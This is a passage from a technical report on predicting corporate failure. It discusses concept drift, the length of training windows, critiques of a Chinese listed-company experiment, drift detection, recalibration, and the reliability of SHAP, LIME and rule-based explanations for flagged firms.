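The base rate is 3% in each of the last three rows, so it can't show which change has happened. When only the mix of firms changes, the old scores are still correct. When every risk rises by half, the scores are too low but still rank the firms correctly. When firms short of cash become riskier than indebted ones, both the scores and the ranking are wrong.

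Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call a change in the mix of firms "virtual drift" and a change in the relation "real drift". They use "concept drift" for both, so a paper that reports concept drift may have found only a new mix of firms. They also distinguish sudden changes, like the pandemic, from gradual ones and from recurring ones, where an old pattern returns after a break. Recurring patterns are probably the best argument for a long window, since a supervisor who trains a model only on the last three good years has no examples of how firms fail in a recession.

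Real data usually contain several changes at once. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, separated them for American mortgages. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% in the 2006 data to 0.58% in the 2010 data, mainly because lenders had become stricter. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it fell from 6.36% to 2.77%, but a model trained on the 2006 data predicted only 2.4% for the 2010 borrowers. The better mix of borrowers should therefore have lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points, and a worse relation between borrowers' characteristics and default added back almost 0.4 points.

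This split is only as good as the 2006 model. If stricter lenders also checked things the model doesn't include, some of the change in mix would appear as a change in the relation. The method still works for companies. A supervisor can apply an old model to a new year's firms and compare predicted and actual failures in each group.

### What another year of data adds

Suppose a supervisor estimates next year's failure rate for a group of similar firms by averaging the last few years. The rate is about 3% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year. Each extra year reduces the sampling error but leaves the average further behind the trend. The typical error, in percentage points, combines the two:

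| Years averaged | 1,000 firms a year | 10,000 firms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.41 | **0.19** |
| 3 | **0.37** | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The supervisor should average three or four years of data with 1,000 firms a year, but one or two years are enough with 10,000. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result with the same structure, in which one part of the error grows with the age of the data and another shrinks as events accumulate. A window that suits a national register of companies may therefore be too short for a few thousand listed ones. Real models also need longer windows than this table suggests, because they estimate many weights rather than one average.

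A developer who retrains a model every year can use a *rolling window*, which drops the oldest year when a new one is added, or an *expanding window*, which keeps all the years. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) compared the two on option prices and found that expanding windows gave more stable performance. Rolling windows adapted better to recent conditions but made neural networks in particular unstable. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested windows of 100 to 2,000 observations on a data stream that changed partway through. The model with the largest window adapted more slowly than the one with the smallest but ended up more accurate. Neither study concerns companies, so although both illustrate the trade-off, they don't show how much past data is best for predicting corporate failure.

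### Fourteen training windows for Chinese companies

Rech and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of the window's length. They started with 33,097 yearly records of Chinese listed companies outside finance, software and research services. Each record has the five ratios used in the Z-score. Half of the runs also used six indicators of AI adoption, based on how often AI-related terms appear in a company's reports and how many AI patents it applies for.

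The test year was always 2023. The first of fourteen training windows covered 2009–2022, and each subsequent window started one year later, so the last covered only 2022. For each window, the researchers trained six types of model, with and without the AI indicators. They computed the limits for extreme values and the scaling of the inputs from the training years alone, then applied them to 2023. They also chose each model's settings within the training window, so the 2023 outcomes did not influence the tuning.

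Training on 2021 and 2022 gave the highest recall, AUC and G-mean for 2023, but also more false alarms. Results had already begun to improve with the windows that started in 2019 and 2020. Training on 2022 alone gave the worst results, which also varied the most. Training on the full history gave results between the best and the worst.

The AUC, which uses no threshold, improved along with recall, so a lower effective threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the higher recall. The threshold could differ between windows because the class weights depend on the share of distressed companies in each one. The models without AI indicators also did best with the two-year window, so those indicators don't explain the pattern. They could have given short windows an advantage because few companies showed any AI activity before 2015, so long windows contain many years in which the indicators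 are nearly all zero.

The experiment looks more like a real forecast than it was. The predictions for 2023 use accounts from 2021. A supervisor who ran the model when those accounts came out, during 2022, would not yet have had a full year of 2022 outcomes to train on. Waiting until the end of 2022 would let the supervisor use the training window that performed best, but would lose much of the warning time.

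The definition of a healthy company also depends on the future. Rech and colleagues count a company as healthy only if it never received the distress label between 2007 and 2023. A company that became distressed in 2023 never appears in the training data as healthy, while one that stayed healthy can appear many times. A flexible model could exploit this by memorising the typical ratios of healthy companies. This leak of future information could make all the AUCs too high. It probably helps long windows more, because they contain more records of each company, so it can't easily explain why a short window performed best.

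### Why the two-year result is fragile

Rech and colleagues support their claims about the AI indicators with significance tests across the 14 windows. Adding the indicators helped the random forest catch an average of 2.36 more distressed companies (p = 0.016). But all 14 windows share the same 51 distressed companies, and neighbouring windows share almost all of their training data.

Suppose the indicators lift the same three distressed companies above the cut-off in all 14 windows. The gain is then identical in every window, so a test across windows would find it highly significant. A test across companies would have only three cases, and a split of three to none, in either direction, happens by chance a quarter of the time. The published tests therefore measure how steady a gain is when the training history changes, but not whether it would appear with other companies.

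Choosing the window raises a similar problem, because Rech and colleagues identified two years as the best length from the 2023 results, which a supervisor at the end of 2022 would not have had. With 51 distressed companies, each additional one the model catches raises recall by about 2 percentage points, so a few borderline companies can determine which of 14 windows ranks first.

Two of the paper's tables also differ on how much the AI indicators raise the AUC. The neural network's AUC rises by 0.009 in the first table but falls by 0.007 in the second, and the random forest's rises by 0.017 in the first and 0.007 in the second. The tables are consistent if the second averages over all three test years, with 14 windows for 2023, 13 for 2022 and 12 for 2021. This average reproduces the second table's figures for all six models to within rounding, and the table's p-values for the AUC fit 39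 observations better than 14. So the statement that AI indicators improve the AUC of every model is true only for 2023. In 2022 they lowered it for logistic regression, the neural network and the support vector machine.

The repeats on 2021 and 2022 are the best check on the result about training windows. In both years, a single year of training data was again the least reliable choice. The better results came mostly from windows of two to four years, but no length was best throughout. These results support including short windows among the candidates and ruling out a single year, but they don't justify a general rule of using two years.

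The three test years also show how easily a changing base rate can look like a failing model. The number of healthy companies per distressed one follows from the published scores for 2021 and 2022, and from the counts for 2023:

| Test year | Healthy companies per distressed one | AUC, logistic regression | F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 35 | 0.878 | 0.300 |
| 2022 | about 67 | 0.825 | 0.139 |
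| 2023 | 75 | 0.880 | 0.126 |

Rech and colleagues cite the lower AUC and the sharp fall in F1 as signs that 2022 was harder to predict. But if the model had made errors at the same rates as in 2021, the scarcity of distressed companies in 2022 would by itself have cut F1 to about 0.19, which is two-thirds of the fall. In 2023 the AUC recovered completely, while F1 fell a little further. A supervisor who tracked only F1 would have seen three years of decline, and might have retrained the model even though it was ranking companies as well as it had before the drop.

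### Other evidence on rolling windows

*Dynamic financial distress prediction using instance selection* (Sun and Li, 2011) compared five ways of choosing training data for models of Chinese listed companies: the full history, only the newest data, windows of fixed size, windows of adaptable size, and selected batches of past data judged useful. Fixed-size windows and batch selection worked best, and models that were updated over time did much better than static ones.

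Sun and Li report gradual and constant virtual drift, meaning a change in the mix of companies. This is a reason to update models, but it doesn't show that the same accounts came to indicate a different risk. Rech and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as confirmation that concept drift in distress data is real.

Other studies vary the method. Han, Hui and Sun (2010), in *Dynamic financial distress prediction modeling based on slip time window*, let an algorithm choose the window's length as conditions change. *Dynamic financial distress prediction based on class-imbalanced data batches* combines a sliding window with rebalancing of the two classes, and reports better results than static models or sliding windows alone. Sun, Sun and colleagues, in *Dynamic class-imbalanced financial distress prediction based on case-based reasoning*, weight past cases by age. This avoids the abrupt cutoff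 of a hard window, in which a failure counts fully one year and not at all the next.

A much larger test, on personal loans, illustrates how easy it is to beat a static model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans and tested boosted trees on each year from 2010 to 2018. A model trained once, on loans from before 2010, had an average AUC of 0.608. Retraining it every year on the previous three years raised this to 0.661. But the static model learned only from loans made between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, an unusual period, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of using recent data from that of avoiding those years. It also doesn't include an expanding window.

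Using a long history doesn't necessarily do harm. Alanis and colleagues used an expanding window that reached back decades and still ranked companies well in two crises. They didn't test shorter windows on the same years, so a short window might have done even better.

### Failures that public support prevented or postponed

A model trained on data that includes 2020 and 2021 can underestimate risk, because public aid kept weak companies alive in those years. According to Gonzalez and Lê, French failures in 2021 were 46% of their 2010–2019 average. If state aid cut every firm's risk to 46% of its normal level, a model trained on 2021 alone would estimate each firm's risk at less than half of normal. With a cost ratio of 10 and a threshold of 9.1%, a supervisor who used that model after the aid ended would flag only firms whose real risk was above about 20%.

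Recalibration could correct that error if aid had helped all firms equally. It probably didn't, since failures later rebounded far more among small and medium-sized firms than among microenterprises. Aid also postponed some failures. A firm that would have failed in 2021 but lasted until 2023 enters the 2021 training data as a survivor, even though its accounts look like those of a failing firm. Training on enough such cases makes a model underestimate the risk of failure for firms with similar accounts.

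The simplest way to handle years distorted by relief payments is to leave them out. In a study of 1.37 million American small-business loans, Yin and colleagues used no outcomes after February 2020, because relief payments "broke the link between covariates and losses" (covariates are the model's inputs). Leaving those years out also discards some failures that would have been informative.

A supervisor can test whether leaving out a year helps. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) describes a suitable design, although for stock markets. The experiment compares a model trained without data from 2020 with one trained without the same number of randomly chosen observations. If dropping 2020 helps and dropping random data doesn't, the year itself was the problem. For company failures, the comparison should use test years after pandemic aid ended.

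The Chinese experiment can't answer this question for Europe, even though its best window consisted of pandemic-era outcomes, because its distress label mostly reflects losses. Aid that keeps a company out of court doesn't necessarily make it profitable. Koodoruth reports that models for US listed companies kept performing strongly on unseen data from 2020 to 2023. But the thesis tests the models on samples in which bankruptcies make up 1%, 5% or 10% of cases, so the result helps little in judging whether their probabilities would have stayed accurate through the large change in the actual bankruptcy rate.

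### Choosing a window from earlier years

A fair choice of window uses only information that the supervisor would have had at the time. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a supervisor has complete outcomes up to 2026 for a model with a one-year horizon. The procedure could go like this:

- Pick a few candidate windows, such as two, four and eight years and the full history.
- For each test year from 2021 to 2025, train every candidate on data that were available before that year's forecasts were due.
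- Add up each candidate's cost at the supervisor's own cost ratio, and choose the one with the lowest total.
- Test the chosen window once on 2026, and report that result.
- Retrain the model on the chosen length of window up to 2026 before using it.

The second step matters most when outcomes or accounts arrive late. If the forecasts for 2024 were due in mid-2023, the training data must include only outcomes known by then, even though the supervisor now has later ones. Results for 2021 should be shown in a separate column because of the aid. Each candidate window's threshold should also be set from the cost ratio. Otherwise, the procedure may select a window only because its threshold happened to work well.

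*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* similarly separates the data used to make choices from the data used for testing. For its 2022 test, it trains the model on data from 2016–2020, checks it on 2021 data, and uses 2022 data only for the final result.

A window chosen using only the data available at the time will usually look worse than one chosen in hindsight. Yin and colleagues measured the difference on mortgages by estimating the seven-year default rate of recent loans at 13 dates. The best window in hindsight had a median error of 43–44%. A rule tuned only on earlier years had an error of 50% with 200,000 loans a year and 62% with 10,000. These errors are large because the period includes the housing crisis, but the comparison is still useful. Rech and colleagues' figures for the two-year window are for a window chosen in hindsight.

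Testing over several years also makes the estimate of recall more precise, because it covers more failures. With about 50 failures a year, five test years provide 250, which reduces the margin of error from about 12 percentage points to about 5. If two training windows still perform about equally well, the longer one is safer because it's more likely to include a recession.

The supervisor can also combine models trained on windows of different lengths instead of choosing one window. The anomaly-detection study above does this so that some models adapt quickly while others stay stable. For corporate failure, the supervisor could average the scores of a model trained on three years of data and one trained on ten. The average needs its own calibration check because averaging can pull the probabilities towards the middle.

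### Watching for drift before the outcomes arrive

If a model scores firms in July 2026 using their 2025 accounts, the full set of one-year outcomes won't be available until July 2027. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish detectors that track a model's errors, and so need these outcomes, from detectors that compare only old and new inputs. The second kind can be used immediately but gives more false signals, because inputs often change in ways that don't matter.

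Rahman and Tabassum use a typical input check. For each numerical input, they find the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and then average these gaps across the inputs. If 30% of last year's firms had debts below a certain level and only 22% of this year's do, the gap at that level is 8 percentage points. The check is worth running if only because a sudden jump in one input may reveal a new accounting rule or a broken data feed.

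But the relation between the inputs and failure can change while the inputs look stable. In France, the median debt of failing firms rose from 25% to 31% of the balance sheet, while that of surviving firms stayed level. If the averages were the same as these medians and 2% of firms failed, average debt across all firms would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points, which a check on the inputs would almost certainly miss.

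The share of firms that the model flags is just as quick to obtain. If it normally flags 3% and suddenly flags 5%, either more firms are in trouble or something has happened to the data. The supervisor should judge the change against past swings, not sampling error. Among 100,000 firms, sampling error on a 3% share is only about 0.1 percentage points, so using it as the threshold would raise an alarm every year over harmless changes. Like the input check, the flagged share does not reveal outdated weights, because a model with outdated weights keeps flagging the same firms.

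Calibration by cohort fills that gap. The supervisor follows each *cohort*, a set of firms scored at the same time, and compares its failures so far with the number expected by that date. To make this comparison correctly, the supervisor needs the cohort's *maturity*, the share of its eventual failures within the horizon that should have happened by then.

The Banque de France's default rates, 1.75% after one year and 3.68% after three, would put the maturity of a three-year forecast at about 48% after the first year. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different cohorts. If the model predicted 1,000 defaults over three years, about 480 should occur in the first. If 600 occur, the supervisor can project a three-year total of 600 / 0.48 = 1,250. Chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 43 from the expected 480, or somewhat more because defaults cluster.

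Newer cohorts have had less time to fail, so anyone who ignores maturity will mistake their low failure counts for improvement. In Yin and colleagues' mortgage data, models that treated these unfinished counts as final were typically off by 59–66% when predicting the default rates of recent loans. Correcting the counts for maturity, based on how defaults grew in older cohorts, cut the error to 49% for the crisis years and 26% afterwards. Training only on cohorts with complete outcomes gave larger errors than using the unfinished counts, at 78% and 116%, because the old cohorts came from a different market. In a later test on small-business loans, whose defaults are closer to corporate failure, the correction cut the error by 73%.

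The problem should be milder with a one-year horizon than with mortgages whose outcomes take seven years to emerge. It also mainly affects the level of the scores. Within a single year's mortgages, the correction changed the AUC by at most 0.001.

Unfinished outcomes are especially bad for software that chooses its own window, because it typically shortens the window when old and new data differ, and an unfinished cohort always differs from a finished one. With 10,000 mortgages a year, one common rule kept an average of 2.9 cohorts and had an error of 79%. With 200,000, it kept only the newest cohort and the error rose to 90%. If an automatic method favours the latest year, a regulator should therefore ask whether that year's outcomes were complete.

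Maturity corrections can themselves mislead when the timing of failure changes. Aid that postpones failures makes a cohort look safer than it is, because fewer of its failures than usual have happened by a given date. Yin and colleagues also calculate that if failures instead arrive 30% faster than before, a correction made two years into a seven-year horizon overstates the final failure rate by 19%.

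### Detecting drift early without too many false signals

The mortgage study shows how long unfinished outcomes can delay the detection of drift. Yin and colleagues ran the Page–Hinkley test, a standard drift detector that adds up deviations from the past average until they pass a limit. The test detected the 2005–2008 rise in defaults in September 2006 when given the final outcomes, which nobody has at the time. It detected the rise in December 2008 with uncorrected outcomes, and a year earlier, in December 2007, with a simple maturity correction. Two more elaborate corrections did not lead to earlier detection than uncorrected outcomes.

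Faster detection has a price. Another detector, ADWIN, compares the older and newer parts of a data stream. Yin and colleagues counted how often it signalled a fall in the default rate, and compared these signals with the 89 it gave on the final outcomes:

| Outcomes used | Signals | False signals | Real changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 120 | 15 | 0 |
| Simple maturity correction | 78 | 3 | 6 |
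| Most elaborate correction | 71 | 2 | 15 |

These counts let several signals match the same real change. If signals and changes are matched one to one, the detector gives 32 false signals and misses 1 change with uncorrected outcomes, and gives 9 false signals and misses 20 changes with the simple correction. The correction reduces total errors only from 33 to 29. Under the same matching rule, it reduced this detector's total errors by 39–73% on small-business loans and court cases, so its value depends on the data.

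Small numbers of failures create a similar trade-off for anyone checking calibration once a year. Suppose a model predicts 50 failures a year, but the true risk has risen by a quarter, so the expected number is 62.5. If the supervisor investigates only when failures exceed 64, a sound model will trigger an investigation in about 2.5% of years, but the supervisor will have only about a 43% chance of detecting the rise in the first year. Adding up two years of outcomes, with the limit adjusted to match, raises this chance to about 68%. Lowering the first-year limit to about 59 has nearly the same effect a year sooner, but a sound model will then trigger needless investigations in about 10% of years.

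When retraining means weeks of validation and a new set of approvals, it may be sensible to wait for the second year. A preliminary look at the data takes much less work, so the threshold for doing one can be lower. Supervisors can also use earlier events, checking whether unpaid trade bills and tax arrears match the scores months before any court filings.

### Recalibrating or retraining

Rahman and Tabassum tested yearly recalibration and yearly retraining on their personal-loan data. Recalibration left the average AUC at 0.608 but reduced the average gap between predicted and observed default rates from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, close to the 2.5 achieved by retraining. Recalibration is therefore enough when risks have moved up or down together, but it can't restore a ranking. Results also varied more from year to year with recalibration than with an unchanged model, perhaps because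 each correction relied on one year's data. Using two or three years would make recalibration steadier but slower to react.

They also tried updating the model only when they detected a problem. They recalibrated it if the inputs had changed moderately and calibration was poor, and retrained it if the inputs had changed a lot. Over nine years, this led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The average AUC was 0.641, which achieved about 60% of the improvement from yearly retraining.

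Rahman and Tabassum estimate the saving at 73%, assuming that a retraining costs five times as much as a recalibration. A public authority's actual saving will depend mostly on its approval process. Rahman and Tabassum's results also somewhat overstate the rule's performance, because they chose its limits using the same nine years they tested it on. They assumed, too, that each year's loan outcomes were known by the next year's update, although many borrowers default later.

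A rule that reacts to inputs would not have helped with the French firms' rising debts, so an authority that uses one should also retrain on a fixed schedule. Yearly retraining is a reasonable default where accounts are annual. Before deciding whether to replace the old model, the authority can run it and the new one on the same firms for a year, then compare the failures that only one flagged.

Firms rescued by an authority's visit enter the next training window as survivors, just as firms saved by aid did in the pandemic years. The retrained model will then underestimate the risk of firms that benefit from a visit, which can undo some of the authority's success. To correct for this, the developer needs a record of which firms received help and when.

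## Tests of whether explanations can be trusted

When a model flags a company, the owner and the examiner who has to defend the flag will want to know why. For random forests and boosted trees, the answer usually comes from a separate explanation tool. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) cites a 2023 European Banking Authority survey in which Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, were the most common such tool in finance. SHAP produces a tidy chart even for a bad model, so the chart needs testing as much as the model does.

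### How SHAP divides a prediction

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players. The winnings are the gap between a firm's score and the average score of a comparison group. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S take the firm's values and the rest take values from the comparison group. The formula gives the average change in the score from switching input i to the firm's value, across every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

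Take an invented model with two inputs:

| | Ample cash | Little cash |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 1% | 3% |
| High debt | 2% | 12% |

A firm with high debt and little cash scores 12%, which is 11 points more than a firm with low debt and ample cash. SHAP divides this gap between debt and cash by averaging over the order in which they are changed. Changing debt first adds 1 point, and changing cash then adds 10. Changing cash first adds 2 points, and changing debt then adds 9. The averages are 5 points for debt and 6 for cash. Eight of the 11 points arise only when high debt and little cash occur together, and SHAP splits those equally between the two.

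The explanation changes if the same firm is compared with one from an industry where every firm borrows heavily. Suppose this comparison firm has high debt and ample cash, and scores 2%. Debt's share then drops to zero and cash accounts for all 10 points, although neither the model nor the flagged firm has changed. A chart that doesn't name its comparison group is therefore incomplete, and an examiner should ask whether the group is all firms, surviving firms or firms in the same industry.

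Correlated ratios cause a harder problem. Suppose another model uses only debt and gives 12% to firms with high debt and 1% to the rest. Half of all firms have high debt, half have little cash, and 80% of those with little cash also have high debt. The average score is 6.5%, which leaves 5.5 points to divide for a firm with high debt and little cash. The division depends on how the software fills in the inputs that it has not yet switched:

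| Source of the missing values | Share of debt | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 5.5 | 0 |
| Only firms that match on the inputs already switched | 3.85 | 1.65 |

When explanation software fills in missing inputs with values from similar firms, it gives cash a share of the credit for a score even though the model never uses cash, because firms with little cash are more likely to have high debt. Drawing the values from all firms avoids this, but it makes the software score combinations that hardly exist, such as a firm with enormous loans and no interest costs. An examiner who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer the second method.

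Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, point out that SHAP assumes inputs are independent when it shuffles their values, so it will perform differently on correlated data. They suggest treating a group of closely related ratios as a single input. That seems sensible for company accounts, where half a dozen ratios may all measure debt.

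### What the model uses and why the firm is in trouble

The 5 points for debt describe how the model reached its score. They don't show how much the score would fall if the firm paid off the debt, which in the invented model is 9 points, from 12% to 3%. The firm's real risk might not fall at all. The firm may have borrowed because it lost its biggest customer, and repaying the loan wouldn't bring the customer back.

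Researchers easily slide from explaining a model's score to explaining what happens to companies. Rech and colleagues found that among the companies with the highest predicted risk, mentions of AI in annual reports lowered the score. They suggest that this could reflect "active retooling and crisis response". That may be right, but their measure counts mentions without adjusting for the length of the report, so it may partly pick out large companies, which write long reports and may find rescuers more easily. SHAP can't distinguish between these explanations. Rech and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, warning that healthy firms may simply be better able to pay for AI.

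### Other ways to explain a flag

SHAP has several alternatives, each of which explains something different. *LIME* creates artificial firms similar to the flagged one, scores them with the model, and fits a simple formula to the scores. *Permutation importance* shuffles one input among all firms and measures how much worse the model predicts. A *counterfactual* is a small change to the firm's figures that would have removed the flag. *NICE* (2021) presents an algorithm for finding counterfactuals. It uses loan approval as its example and argues that a method is useless for this purpose if it can't explain every rejection.

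With a cost ratio of 10 and a threshold of 9.1%, the invented two-input model would flag the firm that scores 12%. Each method would then give something different:

| Method | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Debt adds 5 points, cash adds 6 | Depends on the comparison group |
| LIME | The slopes of a simple formula that holds near this firm | Depends on which artificial firms the software draws |
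| Permutation importance | The fall in AUC after shuffling debt | Describes the whole model, not this firm |
| Counterfactual | With ample cash the score would be 2%, so no flag | The firm may have no way to raise cash |
| Extracted rule | "Flag if debt is high and cash is low" | Only approximates a larger model |
| Readable model | The four-cell table itself | May rank firms less well |

SHAP and permutation importance can disagree without either being wrong. If a model has learned to rely on a meaningless input during training, that input changes the model's scores and gets large SHAP values. But shuffling the input in the test data doesn't make the predictions less accurate, so its permutation importance is about zero. Such a gap probably indicates overfitting.

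### Do explanations identify the true drivers of default?

In real data nobody knows the true importance of each ratio, so explanations can't be checked against it. Alonso and Carbó, of the Banco de España, therefore generated 250 artificial credit data sets, each with 50,000 to 150,000 borrowers, of whom 3–7% defaulted. They set how strongly each input would separate defaulters from the rest, then weakened some inputs with noise, gaps and misplaced values. They trained XGBoost and a neural network on each data set and compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance.

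Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1, with 78% of the weight on the top ten inputs. These are the averages, with the lowest and highest of the 250 results in brackets:

| Model | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.663 (0.337–0.867) | 0.564 (0.297–0.782) |
| Neural network | 0.558 (0.322–0.727) | 0.555 (0.312–0.724) |

A random ranking of the 76 inputs in one of the data sets would score about 0.17. Both methods therefore recover much of the true ranking, though they also miss much of it. In that data set, SHAP correctly ranked the most important input first but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th. SHAP's lead over permutation importance was clear for XGBoost but statistically indistinguishable from zero for the neural network.

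A weakness of the test for regulators is that it compares the explanation with the data, although SHAP explains the model. If the neural network failed to learn that an input matters, a faithful explanation would rank that input low and score worse on the test. This may partly explain the neural network's lower figures, since its average AUC was 0.831 against 0.881 for XGBoost. The "true" ranking is also partly a convention. Alonso and Carbó added up four defects with equal weight, so a given share of missing values counts as much as the same amount of overlap between defaulters and non-defaulters.

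The artificial inputs were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −10% and 10%, whereas real accounting ratios are highly correlated. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge this and leave it for later work. A supervisor could adapt their method by keeping real company accounts, which preserves the correlations, and generating only the outcomes from a known formula. If a developer's SHAP chart can't recover that formula, nobody should rely on the chart when the true formula is unknown.

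### Explanations become less stable when failures are rare

An explanation can change because the tool that produces it is noisy or because the model has changed. LIME is noisy because it draws its artificial firms at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeating it under the same conditions can give different explanations. The paper proposes two indices to measure the problem and tests them on credit-risk data. Drawing more artificial firms reduces the noise, while fixing the software's random seed only hides it by making the output repeatable.

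Explanations can also change when developers retrain the model on a slightly different sample. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested this on British residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. As they made defaults rarer in the training data, both SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable. Results were similar on two public credit data sets.

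Ballegeer and colleagues extended the test to four public data sets of loans and to more types of model. They resampled the training data so that defaults made up between 1% and 30% of it, trained each type of model on 25 different samples at each level, and explained its predictions for the same 300 loans. One of their measures of instability is the standard deviation of an input's contribution divided by its mean. If debt adds 5 points on average across the 25 models, with a standard deviation of 1, the measure is 0.2. Instability generally grew as defaults became rarer and was worst at 1% and 3%, the range where most corporate failure data lie.

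Part of this effect comes from the experiment's design, however. The size of the training sample stayed fixed, so a sample with 1% defaults had a thirtieth as many defaults as one with 30%. The 1% samples had about 7 defaults for the smallest data set, which has 1,000 loans, and about 250 for the largest. The 30% samples also contained every available default, so all 25 models learned from the same ones, while each 1% sample contained a different handful. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a low default rate from the effect of having few defaults to learn from. If a national register has thousands of failures on record, models trained on it may well give much steadier explanations than these results suggest, even if only 1% of firms fail.

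The stability of explanations also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) computes a stability index from LIME explanations, with higher scores being better. On a public dataset of German loans, a random forest scored 0.79 and three kinds of boosted trees scored between 0.64 and 0.71. The forest probably scored higher because it averages many separately grown trees. If two models have nearly the same error costs, an authority could reasonably choose the one with more stable explanations.

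### Cost-sensitive training makes it worse

Ballegeer and colleagues mainly studied the effect of building the cost of each error into training. Their cost-sensitive models penalise a missed default in proportion to the size of the loan. By the measure described above, these models gave less stable explanations than ordinary ones at every default rate in all four data sets. The researchers suggest that training on costs mixes how risky a borrower is with how expensive a mistake would be, so an input's contribution reflects both.

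They present this as a trade-off between saving money and explaining decisions. Their own averages for boosted trees make the trade look poor:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.202 |
| Savings compared with the better of accepting or refusing everyone | 0.475 | 0.491 |
| Relative average expected cost (higher is better) | 0.288 | 0.554 |

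The large gain is in the last row, the measure that the cost-sensitive models were trained to improve. This measure counts a sound borrower with a score of 30% as 30% of a refusal, so models do better on it by giving scores close to 0 or 1, even when the outcome is uncertain. Savings, which depend on actual decisions, hardly changed, and no differences in savings among the models tested were statistically significant. The Brier score became worse than the 0.143 that results from giving every borrower the average default rate.

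Moving a threshold doesn't change a model's scores, so it doesn't change their explanations either. This is another point in favour of Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are and account for misclassification costs when setting the threshold.

### Stable explanations of a failing model

Steady explanations don't show that a model still works. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained models on several data sets, then added noise to the test data. On one artificial data set, the AUC of a random forest fell by about 0.10, to 0.85, but SHAP's top five inputs and their order stayed the same. In other cases, the ranking changed a lot while the AUC barely changed.

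SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs, whether the score is right or wrong, and never uses the outcomes. A supervisor waiting a year for outcomes therefore can't use unchanged SHAP charts as evidence that the model is still working well. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitoring methods and calling for an audit when any one of them raises an alarm. This procedure triggered a call for an audit in every test they list, including several in which the AUC barely changed, so it may produce too many false alarms for routine use.

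### The same company under different training windows

In Rech and colleagues' Chinese experiment, which varied the length of the training history, retraining also changed the explanations. The five financial ratios dominated in every window and mostly kept their direction, but the indicators of AI adoption did not keep theirs. For one distressed company, most AI indicators raised the predicted risk in models trained on long and medium histories. In the model trained only on 2021 and 2022, AI mentions in the company's reports lowered the predicted risk, while its AI patents raised it. That model also gave the company a noticeably lower score.

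In the two-year window, mentions of AI in the management's discussion of results mainly raised predicted distress across the test companies, but they lowered it for this company. An official who used the overall chart to tell this company that mentioning AI had raised its predicted distress would have been wrong.

SHAP may have described each of these models correctly. The changes in sign more likely come from overlap between the AI indicators. One counts AI terms in the whole annual report, and another counts them in the management's discussion, which is part of the report. Total AI patents include invention patents, which also have their own indicator. When two inputs carry almost the same information, a model can put a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other, and a small change in the training data can swap them. The sign of any single AI indicator therefore means very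 little until someone adds up the contributions of all six for each company, which would show whether the group as a whole changes direction.

An authority that retrains its model every year should expect something similar. It can rescore last year's flagged firms with the new model and list those whose main reason has changed. If a firm's accounts are the same but its main reason has changed from debt to cash, the two are probably close substitutes in the model, and a letter to the owner should mention both.

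### Rules extracted from a larger model

Officials may find an if-then rule easier to use than a chart of contributions. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, 2026) extracts such rules from an XGBoost model of 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms, of which 6,695 defaulted between 2015 and 2024. The software starts with 120 candidate sets of rules, then combines and alters them over as many as 500 rounds. It keeps the sets that best copy the model's flags and use the inputs that most influence the model's predictions.

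One of the resulting rules flags a firm in either of these cases:

- Its retained earnings are below −8% of total assets and it is at least 9 but under 41 years old.
- Its cash flow is at most 2% of total assets and it is at least 9 years old.

An accountant can read a rule like that, argue with it and check it against a file, but the rules only approximate the model. The rule sets had an average fidelity of 0.856. Fidelity is the average of the share of model-flagged firms that the rules also flag and the share of unflagged firms that the rules also leave unflagged. If both shares are 86% and the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 firms, the rules flag 860 of the same firms and 1,260 others. More than half of the firms that meet the rules were never flagged by the model, and 140 flagged firms have no rule to explain them.

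If officials like the rules, they can also use them as the early-warning model. The rules must then be tested on actual failures, at the authority's own cost ratio, like any other candidate. A high fidelity score doesn't replace this test, because it measures agreement with XGBoost, which also makes mistakes.

### Limits that better software won't remove

Two models can have identical SHAP values for a firm and respond to a change in opposite ways. Suppose debt is the only input and the comparison group has four firms:

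| Debt, as a share of assets | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 1% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
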